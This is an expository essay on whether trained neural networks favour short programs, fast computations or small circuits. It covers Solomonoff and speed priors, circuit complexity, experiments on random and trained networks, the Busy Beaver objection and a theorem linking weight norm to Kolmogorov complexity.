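# Whether trained neural networks favour short descriptions, fast computations or small circuits

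## Measures of simplicity and the inductive bias of a network

An artificial neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. Many functions match the examples equally well but differ on other inputs, and inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one of these functions over another. Theorists have described ideal learners whose bias they can write as a formula. Some favour functions with short programs, some favour programs that are both short and fast, and some favour small circuits of logic gates. Researchers disagree about which of these ideals, if any, a trained network resembles. It is hard to compare networks with learners that favour fast programs, because a network does the same amount of arithmetic whatever its weights are.

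### Why examples do not determine a function

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber uses the series 2, 4, 6, 8 as an example. Most people continue it with 10. But the formula n^5 − 5n^4 − 15n^3 + 125n^2 − 224n + 120 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as n runs from 1 to 4, and it gives 250 at n = 5. The four numbers don't rule the formula out. People reject it because they already prefer simpler rules.

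A function that takes seven binary digits and returns one has 2^7 = 128 possible inputs. Its truth table, the full list of its outputs, is therefore a string of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 such functions. If a learner sees the right output for 64 of the inputs, each of the other 64 entries can still be 0 or 1, so 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit the data perfectly. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, and a learner that picked at random among the fitting functions did no better than chance on the unseen inputs. This is expected, because for any unseen input half of the fitting functions return 1 and half return 0.

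In the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples when all yes-or-no problems are weighted equally. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, connect the theorems to David Hume's eighteenth-century question of what justifies expecting past patterns to continue. They reply that the result depends on the equal weighting. Nearly every function in the full set is patternless, and the problems people care about do not look like random draws from that set. A learner can therefore beat chance on real problems if its bias suits them, but it will do worse than chance on problems of some other kind.

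### The prior over functions

A network's bias begins with how its weights map to functions. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) define the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each weight setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their weights, leaves the output unchanged. Some functions may therefore take up much more of the weight space than others, and a random draw of weights will produce them more often.

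The prior over functions records these shares. It is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f, before any training:

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the distribution from which the weights are drawn, and the bracketed term is 1 if the network with weights θ computes f and 0 otherwise. For a small network, researchers estimate P(f) by sampling millions of weight settings and counting how often each function appears.

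By Bayes' rule, a function f that fits the training set S has probability P(f)/P(S) after training data are taken into account, where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit S. Every other function has probability zero. The ratio between the probabilities of any two functions that fit is the same as it was under the prior. Repeatedly drawing random weights until a setting makes no errors on S would produce functions with exactly these probabilities.

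Gradient descent trains a network by starting from one random setting of the weights and changing it in small steps that reduce the error. Engineers often add weight decay, which reduces the weight norm, a measure of the total size of the weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues assume, informally by their own account, that training is roughly equally likely to reach any error-free setting. To the extent that this assumption fails, a trained network's inductive bias is the prior over functions plus whatever the training procedure adds, and a measurement on random networks covers only part of that bias.

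### Short programs

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Given a universal machine U, which can run any program,

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where |p| is the length of the program p. The complexity of a yes-or-no function is the complexity of its truth table. A table of 128 zeros has a very short program. Most tables have none much shorter than themselves. As Goldblum and colleagues recall, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of the strings of a given length can lose k bits or more, so at most one in 2^27 of the seven-input functions (one in about 134 million) has a program of 100 bits or fewer.

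No algorithm can compute K for every string, so experimenters use stand-ins such as the length of a compressed file. K also depends on the choice of reference machine U. Changing U shifts K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. This constant matters little for very long strings, but for a table of 128 bits it can outweigh everything else. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that training a language model approximates an ideal learner based on program length, but their construction overuses the freedom to choose U by moving the trained weights into the machine, where they don't count towards program length.

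That ideal learner goes back to Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. His prior is the probability that a universal machine produces x when coin flips supply its program:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p that output x

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so this is a description-length prior. Solomonoff's own version also counts outputs that only begin with x, because he wanted to predict how a sequence continues. Both versions require that no program is the beginning of another, so that the weights cannot add up to more than 1. In the version above, the shortest program dominates the sum, so M(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor. The formula does not include running time, so a program that takes a trillion years has the same weight as one of the same length that takes a microsecond.

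### Putting time into the measure

Leonid Levin proposed a measure that charges for both. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey of the links between learning and compression, give it as

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log t }

over all programs p that output x, where t is the number of steps p takes and the logarithm, to base 2, is rounded up. One extra bit of program costs as much as a doubling of the running time. The charge for time is mild, then: a million steps cost about 20 bits. Any string has a fallback, a program that simply contains the string and prints it. By that route Kt(x) is never more than |x| + log |x| plus a constant, a bound that *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) derives in one line.

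A speed prior is a prior that penalises running time as well as program length, and there is more than one. Schmidhuber built his from a procedure, FAST, that runs all programs side by side in phases. In phase i, every program of length at most i gets 2^(i−|p|) steps. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, and Schmidhuber gives it half the weight:

S(x) = Σ_i 2^(−i) Σ 2^(−|p|), the inner sum running over the programs that output x in phase i

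It looks as if S(x) should come out as 2^(−Kt(x)), since a program first finishes in the phase whose number is its length plus the logarithm of its running time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that it does not. A program that finishes in phase i has already paid |p| + log t through the factor 2^(−i), and the inner sum then charges for its length once more. Up to a constant factor, the result is

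S(x) ≈ Σ 2^(−2|p|) / t

Schmidhuber's speed prior counts program length twice. In his coin-flipping version of the procedure, each bit of a program is chosen by a coin flip, and reading that bit also halves the time remaining. Filan and colleagues define a second prior, Σ 2^(−|p|)/t, which counts length once and so follows 2^(−Kt) directly. Because of this difference, the two priors can rank the same pair of programs in opposite orders. Schmidhuber's S(x) still never exceeds 2^(−Kt(x)), and under either prior the total weight of strings that no program can produce within t steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

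The other way to bring in time is to set a deadline. Time-limited description length is the length of the shortest program that finishes within a fixed number of steps t:

K^t(x) = min { |p| : U outputs x from p within t steps }

Goldberg and colleagues stress that the time limit t has to be fixed in advance. Programs that print x within t steps are compared only by length, and a program that takes even one step longer is excluded. A program can print x from a stored copy under any time limit, so K^t(x) is at most |x| plus a constant, a fact that *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) calls central to the measure.

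### Circuits

Programs can loop, and a loop lets a few lines of code stand for an enormous amount of work. Circuits cannot. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a simple operation such as AND, OR or NOT on the outputs of earlier gates, with no path that leads back to where it started. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is the time the circuit takes if gates work in parallel. The circuit size of a function is the size of the smallest circuit that computes it:

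Size(f) = min { number of gates in C : C computes f }

and the smallest possible depth has the same form, with depth in place of the gate count. (One often cannot have both minima in the same circuit.)

Wyeth and Sturtivant (2023), in *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory*, propose a prior over functions based on circuit size. It picks a size of g gates with probability 2^(−(g+1)), then picks a circuit of that size at random. A function's weight is the probability that the circuit computes it. They list two advantages over Solomonoff's prior. It does not require choosing a universal machine, since converting between standard sets of gates is simple, and it avoids the risk of a program that never halts, since evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its number of gates.

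A small circuit can easily be turned into a short, fast program that lists the gates and evaluates them in order. Wyeth and Sturtivant point out that translating a program into a circuit means writing out its whole history of computation, so a short program that runs for a long time becomes a very large circuit. Circuit size is therefore closer to a sum of length and time than to length alone. Complexity theorists make this precise with KT (a different measure from Levin's Kt), the smallest sum of a function's description length and the time needed to look up any one entry of its truth table. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates a theorem by Eric Allender and co-authors that, for a function with m inputs, circuit size and KT plus m are each bounded by a fixed polynomial in the other. Measures related in this way can still differ greatly, and Wyeth and Sturtivant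 suspect that these two do not capture the same idea.

Kt grows with the logarithm of the running time, whereas KT grows linearly with the running time and circuit size grows linearly with the number of gates. A learner with a circuit prior therefore penalises long computations far more heavily than one with a speed prior.

### Two programs compared

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Two programs, A and B, each print a truth table for a seven-input function, and both tables match the 64 training examples. Program A is 100 bits long and runs for 2^40 steps, about a trillion. Program B is 130 bits long, with 128 bits for a stored table of answers and two for instructions, and it runs for 2^7 steps, one for each entry.

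| Measure | Program A | Program B | More weight to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program length, as in K | 100 | 130 | A, by 2^30 |
| Length plus log of time, as in Kt | 100 + 40 = 140 | 130 + 7 = 137 | B, by 2^3 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior, twice the length plus log of time | 200 + 40 = 240 | 260 + 7 = 267 | A, by 2^27 |
| Length with a deadline of 2^20 steps | excluded | 130 | B |
| Length with a deadline of 2^40 steps | 100 | 130 | A, by 2^30 |
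| Gates when written out as a circuit | about 2^40 | a few hundred | B |

The circuit for B is a cascade of two-way switches. The first input digit selects half of the table, the next selects half of what is left, and so on. This takes 127 switches of about three gates each, with a depth of about 15. The circuit for A, with no shortcut, needs at least one gate for each step of the run. Under a prior that halves the weight with each gate, A's circuit gets less weight than B's by a factor with hundreds of billions of digits, whereas Kt separated the two programs by a factor of eight.

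The table compares programs, but a function can have more than one program. A's function could also be stored as a lookup table, which would take the same 130 bits and 2^7 steps as B. Its Kt is then 137, the same as that of B's function. A learner that follows Kt therefore has no reason to prefer A's function to B's. Exploiting the regularity that made A short takes too many steps, so Kt treats A's function like a patternless one. The same is true of circuit size, since a few hundred gates suffice for any function of seven inputs. Lookup tables quickly become impractical as inputs get longer. A function of 100 binary digits has a table of 2^100 entries, which nobody can store. If such a function is computed by a short, slow procedure with no shortcut, it has low K but needs an impractically large circuit.

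### What a forward pass costs

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. A standard network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The width of a layer is the number of units in it, and the depth of the network is the number of layers. If each unit instead output 1 when its weighted sum reached a threshold and 0 otherwise, the network would be a threshold circuit, which Goldberg and colleagues describe as a discrete analogue of a neural network. Training changes what each unit computes but not the wiring, which the designer fixes.

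The amount of computation in one pass through a network depends only on its wiring. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output, so one pass takes 7 × 40 + 40 × 40 + 40 × 1 = 1,920 multiplications. That number is the same whether every weight is zero and the network gives the same answer to every input, or the weights encode an intricate rule learned in training. On ordinary hardware, multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number.

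The network cannot carry out program A step by step, because a trillion steps do not fit into 1,920 multiplications. But Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that their network can express almost all of the 2^128 functions of seven inputs, so it can very probably produce A's answers another way, if only by storing them in its weights. The limit on multiplications rules out a function only when every procedure for computing that function is too big.

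### A limit or a preference

Computation can enter a learner's bias as a hard limit or as a graded preference. A hard limit separates hypotheses that fit within it from those that do not, without ranking the hypotheses in either group; K^t treats time in this way. A graded preference, which is how Kt treats time, excludes nothing but reduces a hypothesis's weight slightly for each additional bit, step or gate. If A ran for 2^37 steps instead of 2^40, Kt would rate A and B equal, and each further halving of A's time would double its weight relative to B. Under a hard limit of 2^20 steps, these reductions would make no difference as long as A still exceeded the limit.

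Whether a learner has a hard limit on complexity or a graded preference for simplicity affects how well it does. Mingard and colleagues prevented learners of Boolean functions from using any function above a chosen complexity. When this cap was below the complexity of the true function, the learners typically could not fit the training data. When it was above, the error of a learner with no preference among the permitted functions grew steadily as the cap rose, because more wrong functions fitted the data. Raising the cap hardly affected a network with a strong graded bias towards simple functions. Goldblum and colleagues similarly conclude that a flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions can work for both small and large data sets, whereas a rigidly constrained model suits only some. Filan and colleagues compare their speed prior with an older predictor by Vladimir Vovk,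 which requires the user to choose limits on description length and computation time beforehand and cannot predict anything that exceeds them. Their prior requires no such limits and succeeds on anything that a program can estimate in polynomial time.

A network certainly has the limit. It is much less clear where a preference for speed could come from. Treat the weights as the program and the fixed wiring as the machine that runs it. Every program on this machine takes the same time T, so the prior that follows Kt gives each of them a weight of 2^(−|p|)/T. The T is common to all of them and cancels as soon as one compares two. What remains is 2^(−|p|), a description-length prior with a deadline that every candidate meets. A uniform running time seems to leave a speed penalty nothing to act on. (A language model that writes text before it answers runs the pass many times over, so its total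 time does vary.)

Running time may be the wrong measure. A network can compute its answer in an early layer and copy it through the later ones, or use only a few dozen units while the rest contribute nothing. The hardware does as much work as if every layer and unit mattered, but the circuit that produces the answer is shallower or smaller. Networks could therefore still favour functions that need less computation, measured by the gates or layers in use, if such functions take up more of the space of weights or training finds them more easily. Otherwise, the fixed forward pass only limits which functions a network can compute, and any preference among those functions has nothing to do with speed.

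## The case for description length: measurements on random and trained networks

A fixed running time does not explain why a network computes one function rather than another. A group at Oxford has argued since 2018 that description length does. They say that random weights produce functions with short descriptions far more often than other functions, and that training largely preserves this bias. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025; preprint 2023) has the fullest measurements.

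This work began in 2018, when Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis introduced the parameter-function map. They drew random weights for a common kind of network, whose units replace negative sums with zero, and found that the probability of a function falls off exponentially as its description gets longer. This preference for short descriptions could explain why networks generalise, but nobody could weaken it much in those networks, so some other property might have been responsible. The 2025 paper instead uses tanh units, which squash their sum smoothly to a value between −1 and 1. Drawing larger weights in these networks weakens the preference, so an experimenter can check whether generalisation suffers.

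### What random weights produce

Mingard and colleagues used networks with seven binary inputs, ten hidden layers of 40 units and one output. They drew the weights 10^8 times from a bell curve centred on zero, varying its standard deviation σ_w from 1 to 8, and recorded the 128-bit truth table that each draw produced.

As a stand-in for K they used a measure based on the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm of 1976, which reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces, starting a new piece whenever it meets a pattern that has not occurred before. For a string x of n bits that cuts into N(x) pieces,

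K_LZ(x) = log₂(n) × [N(x) + N(x reversed)] / 2

A string of n bits scores log₂(n) if it is all zeros or all ones. For a table of 128 bits, each piece adds 7 to the score, so the all-zero table scores 7 and the alternating table 0101…, which divides into three pieces, scores 21. The most irregular tables in a random sample scored about 179. This is more than the 128 bits needed to write the table out, because the measure exaggerates differences at the top of the scale.

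For networks with σ_w = 1, the probabilities respect a bound:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the complexity measure and the type of network but not on f. The bound takes its form from the theorem that relates Solomonoff's prior to 2^(−K). For networks, the researchers offer it as a theoretically motivated fit to the data. Because it is only an upper limit, it implies that functions with long descriptions are rare, but not that functions with short descriptions are common.

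The distribution is extremely uneven. When Mingard and colleagues ranked the functions by frequency, the probabilities closely followed 1/(89 × rank). On that curve, the most common function appears about once in 89 draws. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, any given one would appear about once in 3 × 10^38 draws.

How strong must such a preference be to matter? There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so complex functions have numbers on their side. If each has probability proportional to 2^(−αK), the total probability of complexity K is

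P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

At α = 1 the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. At α = 0.9 the total probability of a level still doubles with every ten bits of complexity. The measured P(K) was nearly flat for σ_w = 1, which matches α = 1. For σ_w = 8 it rose steeply with complexity, even though those networks also favour individual simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at σ_w = 8 the simplest functions are each about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. But the average probability is 3 × 10^(−39), so each of the simplest functions still appears only about three times in 10^14 draws.

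Large weights have this effect because of what happens to signals in a deep tanh network. With small weights, in what physicists call the ordered regime, the signals from different inputs grow more alike from layer to layer. With large weights, in the chaotic regime, even similar inputs end up with unrelated signals. Mingard and colleagues show that in the limit of infinite width, depth and weight size the outputs for different inputs behave like independent coin flips. Every function then has the same probability and the preference for simplicity is gone. A ten-layer network with σ_w = 8 is part of the way there. (Networks of the 2018 kind hardly respond to σ_w, so the choice of unit matters.)

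### Predicting what training finds

Mingard and colleagues then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, stopping as soon as they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples, and repeated the training from 1,000 random starts for each target function. The σ_w = 1 networks made far fewer errors than the σ_w = 8 networks on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. The function that the σ_w = 1 networks found most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks usually found a more complex one. In one test with 100 training examples, 10,000 samples of the σ_w = 1 networks produced no solution with a complexity much above 70, and 10,000 samples of the σ_w = 8 networks produced none with a complexity much below 70.

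More impressively, the researchers could predict these outcomes from random networks alone. Their calculation multiplies the prior by a likelihood, the chance that a function makes no error on m randomly chosen examples. If f is wrong on a fraction ε(f) of all inputs, that chance is about (1 − ε(f))^m. Averaged over training sets S of size m, Bayes' rule becomes

P(f | S) ≈ P(f) × (1 − ε(f))^m / P(S)

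With 64 examples, the likelihood is about 4% for a function that is wrong on one input in twenty, and about one in 100 million for a function that is wrong on one in four. Nobody can evaluate the formula for each of the 2^128 functions, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity. For each K, they multiplied P(K) by the average likelihood of the five most accurate functions they had found at that complexity.

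The likelihood depends on the target and the amount of data, not on the network. It peaks near the target's complexity, and the peak sharpens with more data. A flat P(K) leaves the peak roughly where it is. The prior at σ_w = 8 rises steeply with K, so multiplying the likelihood by it shifts the result towards functions that are too complex. The calculated distributions closely matched those of the trained networks in both regimes, for several targets and training-set sizes, so training did not correct the chaotic networks' prior bias towards complex functions. It made little difference whether the average used one, five or fifty functions.

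This is good evidence that the prior shapes what small networks learn, but the match is coarse because it concerns only the complexity of the learned functions. Two procedures could learn different functions of the same complexity.

The researchers also trained fully connected networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Test error rose with σ_w and with depth, as expected if both push the network further into the chaotic regime. When they gave some of the MNIST images random labels, which makes the target more complex, the ordered networks lost much of their advantage. These networks are too large for the likelihood calculation, and the researchers used a different complexity measure, the share of images that have a differently classified point close by. This measures how densely the boundaries between classes are packed, which is quite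 different from program length.

### Whether gradient descent samples from the prior

The prediction works only if SGD finds the functions that fit the data in roughly the same proportions as the prior. One could test this by comparing SGD with random search, which draws weights until they fit the data and so samples from the prior by construction. But random search needs about 1/P(S) draws to fit a training set S, which is impractical for all but small problems.

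As a random network gets wider, its outputs approach a Gaussian process, which is much easier to calculate with, so researchers use one to approximate the probability that a random network computes a given function. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, a 2021 paper by Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis, used this method to compare the probability that SGD reaches a function with that function's probability under the prior, given the training data. Mingard and colleagues report that the two agree to a first approximation for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on images of digits and clothing and on film reviews, at ordinary training settings. They found the same on the seven-input functions, using a network 16,384 units wide in which they trained only the last layer. Chiang and colleagues (2023) also argue that explaining generalisation does not require any special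 bias of gradient descent.

The "almost" in that title is an important qualification. Mingard and colleagues claim to address only why networks generalise at all, not what makes one training recipe better than another. They mention work in which small batches improved accuracy by up to 5%, which the prior cannot explain. Gaussian processes of this kind also leave out how training changes a network's internal features, which probably matters for large networks and large data sets.

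In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) present a more recent challenge. They trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 from 25 initial weight scales between 0.1 and 2.5, and measured how much the average test accuracy varied with the initial scale. A large spread means the result of training still depends on where it began.

| Training procedure (batches of 128) | Spread in test accuracy |
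|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 26.5 points |
| Adam | 4.3 points |
| AdamW | 4.7 points |
| Muon | 4.0 points |
| SGD, well-tuned recipe with weight decay | 0.0 points |

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and Adam, AdamW and Muon are training methods that adapt their steps during training. With SGD at a low learning rate, networks that started with small weights reached 85.0% accuracy and those that started with the largest weights reached 58.6%, although all of them fitted at least 99.5% of the training data. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 left the gap essentially unchanged. Larger steps and weight decay removed the gap, and the tuned recipe reached 94.2% accuracy.

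The match between prior and outcome in the seven-input experiments may therefore depend on training that stops at zero error and preserves much of the starting point. In Das and colleagues' experiments, a network could fit the data while still being influenced by its initial weights, but the training procedures engineers use in practice mostly erased the effect of scale.

However, training can erase the effect of the initial scale without removing the preference for simplicity. A network that reaches 94.2% from any starting scale clearly still has a bias that suits photographs. Das and colleagues' networks also contain batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer and so cancels most of the effect of weight size on the function that a random network computes. Changing the scale in such a network mainly changes how large the training steps are relative to the weights. It has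 little of the effect seen in the Oxford experiments, where it moved networks between an ordered and a chaotic prior. The results weaken the claim that one can infer a modern network's bias from its initial weights, but they leave open whether the training that erases the effect of scale also favours short descriptions.

### Trading model cost against fit

If trained networks behave like learners that look for short descriptions, they should accept a more complicated rule only once they have enough data to justify it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned this into a numerical prediction. Suppose one wants to transmit the labels of N examples to someone who already has the inputs. One can send a model p, which takes L(p) bits, and then the corrections it needs, which take D(p) bits per example on average:

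total cost = L(p) + N × D(p)

A crude model has a low L and a high D. An accurate but complicated model has the reverse. The complicated model becomes the cheaper one when

N > [L(complicated) − L(crude)] / [D(crude) − D(complicated)]

To test this, Marty and colleagues modified Coloured MNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits. The network must decide whether a digit is at least 5. The tint is a shortcut, but red goes with one answer in some images and with the opposite answer in the rest. In some experiments, a column of pixels at the edge of the image carries a watermark that indicates which pairing applies. The watermarks come from two banks of random patterns, and a network can use them only by memorising which bank each pattern belongs to.

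In one experiment without watermarks, the tint matched the answer in 75% of images and the shape of the digit always did. A model that uses only the tint therefore needs about 0.81 bits of correction per image, while a perfect model of digit shapes needs none. If the shape model took 1,000 more bits to describe than the tint model (an invented figure), the switch from tint to shape would come at about 1,230 images. In another experiment, the tint alone was useless, the shape was right 85% of the time, and each bank held 50 watermarks. Relying on shape then requires about 0.61 bits of correction per image, which a network can avoid by memorising 100 watermark patterns and combining them with the tint. The theory predicts that networks will rely on shape at moderate N and switch to the watermarks when N is large.

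Marty and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on data sets of many sizes. To detect which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how far accuracy dropped. Across all the settings they tried, the predicted and observed data set sizes at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. As predicted, networks switched at smaller data set sizes when the shortcut was noisier and at larger sizes when the bank of watermarks was larger. The theory predicts an abrupt switch, but the networks changed over gradually.

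The meaning of this result depends on how they measured L(p). K is uncomputable, so in its place they used prequential coding: train a network on the first examples, use it to encode the next ones, retrain with those included, and so on. The model cost is the excess paid on the way to the final level of performance,

L(p_N) ≈ Σ_i [loss of p_i on example i − loss of p_N on example i]

where p_i is the network trained on the examples before i, and the loss is the number of bits it needs to encode the right label. To price a single feature, they trained on data in which they had shuffled all the others. A feature is therefore simple if a network of the same kind learns it from few examples.

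This is nearly circular. The experiment shows that how quickly networks learn each feature alone predicts which feature they will use when several compete. That is a real finding, since the features could have interfered with one another, but it does not show that the quickly learned features have short programs. If networks favoured small circuits instead, they would learn features with small circuits quickly, and the same formula would work. The researchers set only one ingredient of complexity independently of any network, the number of watermarks. A longer list of patterns to memorise takes both a longer program and more gates, so this number cannot separate the two explanations.

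### What functions of seven inputs cannot separate

The Oxford measurements have a similar weakness. Mingard and colleagues recalculated P(K) with two other measures in place of Lempel-Ziv complexity. They used entropy, which here depends only on the proportion of ones in the truth table, and the length of the shortest logical formula of a certain standard type. The three sets of curves differ in detail, but in all of them the chaotic networks lie much closer to random functions than the ordered ones do. The overall shape of the prior is therefore similar under all three measures, so these results give no grounds for preferring program length to the other two as the description of what networks favour.

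Entropy can't be the whole explanation. Mingard and colleagues report that the alternating table 0101… is much more common than average among functions with equal numbers of zeros and ones, all of which have the same entropy. This is the table of the function that returns its last input digit. That function has a short program and needs no gates, so the result supports a preference for short programs and a preference for small circuits equally.

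Functions this small cannot separate description length from running time or circuit size by much, because a lookup table gives each of them a small circuit and a fast program. Lempel-Ziv complexity adds a further problem, because decompression is fast. A table with a low score therefore has a short description that can be decoded quickly, so the score approximates Kt or time-limited description length as well as it approximates K. A table whose only short programs are slow would get a high score, as a random table does, and would count as complex in the experiments.

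Some of the evidence fits none of these measures well. With five inputs, the table 0011 repeated eight times is the function that returns the fourth digit, and ordered networks learn it. The table 1001 repeated eight times is the function that checks whether the last two digits are equal, and it never appeared in 10^8 random draws. Yet both tables are half ones, and Lempel-Ziv parsing splits both into four pieces in either direction, giving each a complexity of 20. Circuit size ranks them in the right order, since copying a digit takes no gates and comparing two takes one to five, depending on which gates are allowed. But a difference of a few gates seems too small to explain a frequency below one in 100 million. Parity, the function that checks whether the number of ones is even, also has a short program, and networks trained on 16 of its 32 five-digit inputs did worse than chance on the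 rest. With seven inputs and 100 examples, networks learned both parity and the equality check well, so enough data can overcome the prior.

### The Busy Beaver objection

Critics of the description-length view have a more extreme example, the function that adds BB(9) to its input. BB(9), the ninth Busy Beaver number, is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) with nine states can take before it halts, if it starts on a blank tape. It has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. A program for the function needs only the record-holding machine's table of rules, which takes about a hundred bits, and instructions to run that machine, count its steps and add the input. Nobody knows which machine holds the record, but K depends only on such a program existing, so the function has a very low K. No network that anyone could build can compute it,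 so its prior probability is zero, whereas a prior proportional to 2^(−K) would make it one of the likelier functions.

The objection applies even to yes-or-no functions, if the procedure for computing them is short but slow and there is no faster one.

The best reply to this objection is that the measurements never supported the claim it attacks. Under the bound P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b), common functions must be simple, but simple functions can be rare or absent. Mingard and colleagues give a reason to expect that these exceptions take up little of the prior. In theory developed for maps with discrete inputs, an output whose probability is far below the bound can come only from unusually simple inputs. Most weight settings are patternless, so if the theory carries over to networks, random weights will seldom produce an exception. Description length could then be a good guide to which functions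 random networks produce, even though it is a poor guide to which functions they could be made to produce.

Under that reply the bound holds, but the analogy with Solomonoff's learner fails, because that learner would eventually learn the BB(9) function from examples. At most, networks favour short descriptions among the functions that fit into one forward pass, which is closer to favouring low time-limited description length than low K. Every function in that group has a circuit no larger than the network, so drawing random weights can never produce a function that has a short program but no feasible circuit.

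The two views can still make different predictions about functions that apply one rule in many places. A program that copies a string of digits uses a loop, so it is as short for a thousand digits as for ten. A fully connected network has separate weights for each output digit and has to learn to copy each one. If its training examples are all odd binary numbers, the last digit is always 1, so a network that always outputs 1 there fits the data perfectly. Learning to copy the other digits does not make it copy the last one. For a learner that favours short programs, "copy everything" is the simpler rule because it needs no exception for the last digit, but if the learner instead counts the operations at each position separately, a constant last digit takes no more operations than a copied one.

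## The case for description length: proofs about weights and programs

A looped network applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can copy a thousand digits with the same weights that copy ten. This makes it much more like a program, and Musat (2026) proved an exact relation between the two in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. In looped networks of a certain kind, the smallest weight norm needed to compute a function depends, in the limit, only on the length of the function's shortest program.

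Musat's networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each input symbol and lets each position use information from the others. Musat's version runs a single block of layers repeatedly, adds one blank position per pass as extra memory, and halts when a designated unit signals. With unlimited passes and memory, such networks are Turing-complete, so they can compute anything a program can. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed precision δ and no larger than a fixed maximum.

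The norm is the sum of |θ_i|^p over all weights θ_i, for any fixed p of at least 1. With p = 2 it is the sum of squares that weight decay reduces. The theorem is

min ‖θ‖_p^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where the minimum runs over networks of every size that compute f, and the sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. A weight of the smallest non-zero size contributes δ^p to the norm, so the left-hand side is the number of such weights that the norm would pay for. If K(f) is 10^6 bits, log₂ K(f) is about 20, and the function needs about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size.

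### Programs stored in the positions of weights

Each of those 50,000 weights has to encode about 20 bits. Almost all of that information is in the positions of the non-zero weights, because a weight of the smallest size can vary only in its sign, which gives one bit.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Let N be the norm divided by δ^p, so that the network has at most N non-zero weights. Musat deletes every unit that receives only zero weights, after which each weight matrix has at most about N rows and N columns. The program then lists how many non-zero weights each row contains, which takes a number of bits proportional to N, and gives the column of each one, which takes log₂ N bits per weight. The values take another multiple of N bits in total. Adding a fixed program that runs any network from such a list gives

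K(f) ≤ N log₂ N + O(N)

where O(N) stands for at most a constant times N. A function with a high K therefore can't have a network with a small norm. Writing out a row address for every weight as well would double the leading term, and the bound would no longer match the other half of the proof.

The other half turns a program into a network. It stores the program in the pattern of non-zero entries in a square matrix with b rows, where k entries equal δ and the rest are zero. A 4-by-4 matrix with three non-zero entries has 560 possible patterns, enough to encode 9 bits, or three per non-zero weight. Larger and sparser matrices store more bits per non-zero weight, and for long programs this number approaches the logarithm of the program's length. The network reads the pattern one entry per pass, using one counter for the row and one for the column. The whole reading circuit, including the counters,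 needs only about 11b more non-zero weights. Once the program is in memory, the network runs it by simulating a universal machine.

The two halves agree only for very long programs. At a million bits, Musat's matrix would have about 375,000 non-zero entries, while the limiting formula gives about 50,000. Even at a trillion bits, the matrix would have about twice as many as the formula gives. A tighter packing would narrow the gap, but the figure of 50,000 illustrates how the formula behaves and does not describe a network that anyone has built.

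Musat also derives a generalisation bound: if a network fits n random examples perfectly and halts on every input, its error rate is, with high probability, below roughly (N log₂ N + CN)/n for some constant C. With N = 50,000, the term N log₂ N alone is about 780,000, so the bound is uninformative unless there are at least that many examples.

### Running time, training and random weights

The theorem does not take running time into account. The matrix for a million-bit program has about 6.3 million entries, so the network would make millions of passes before it started to run the program. Even the function that adds BB(9) to its input has a looped network with few non-zero weights, which would simulate every step of the record-holding machine. For these networks, minimising the norm favours programs that are short in the sense of K, regardless of how long they take to run.

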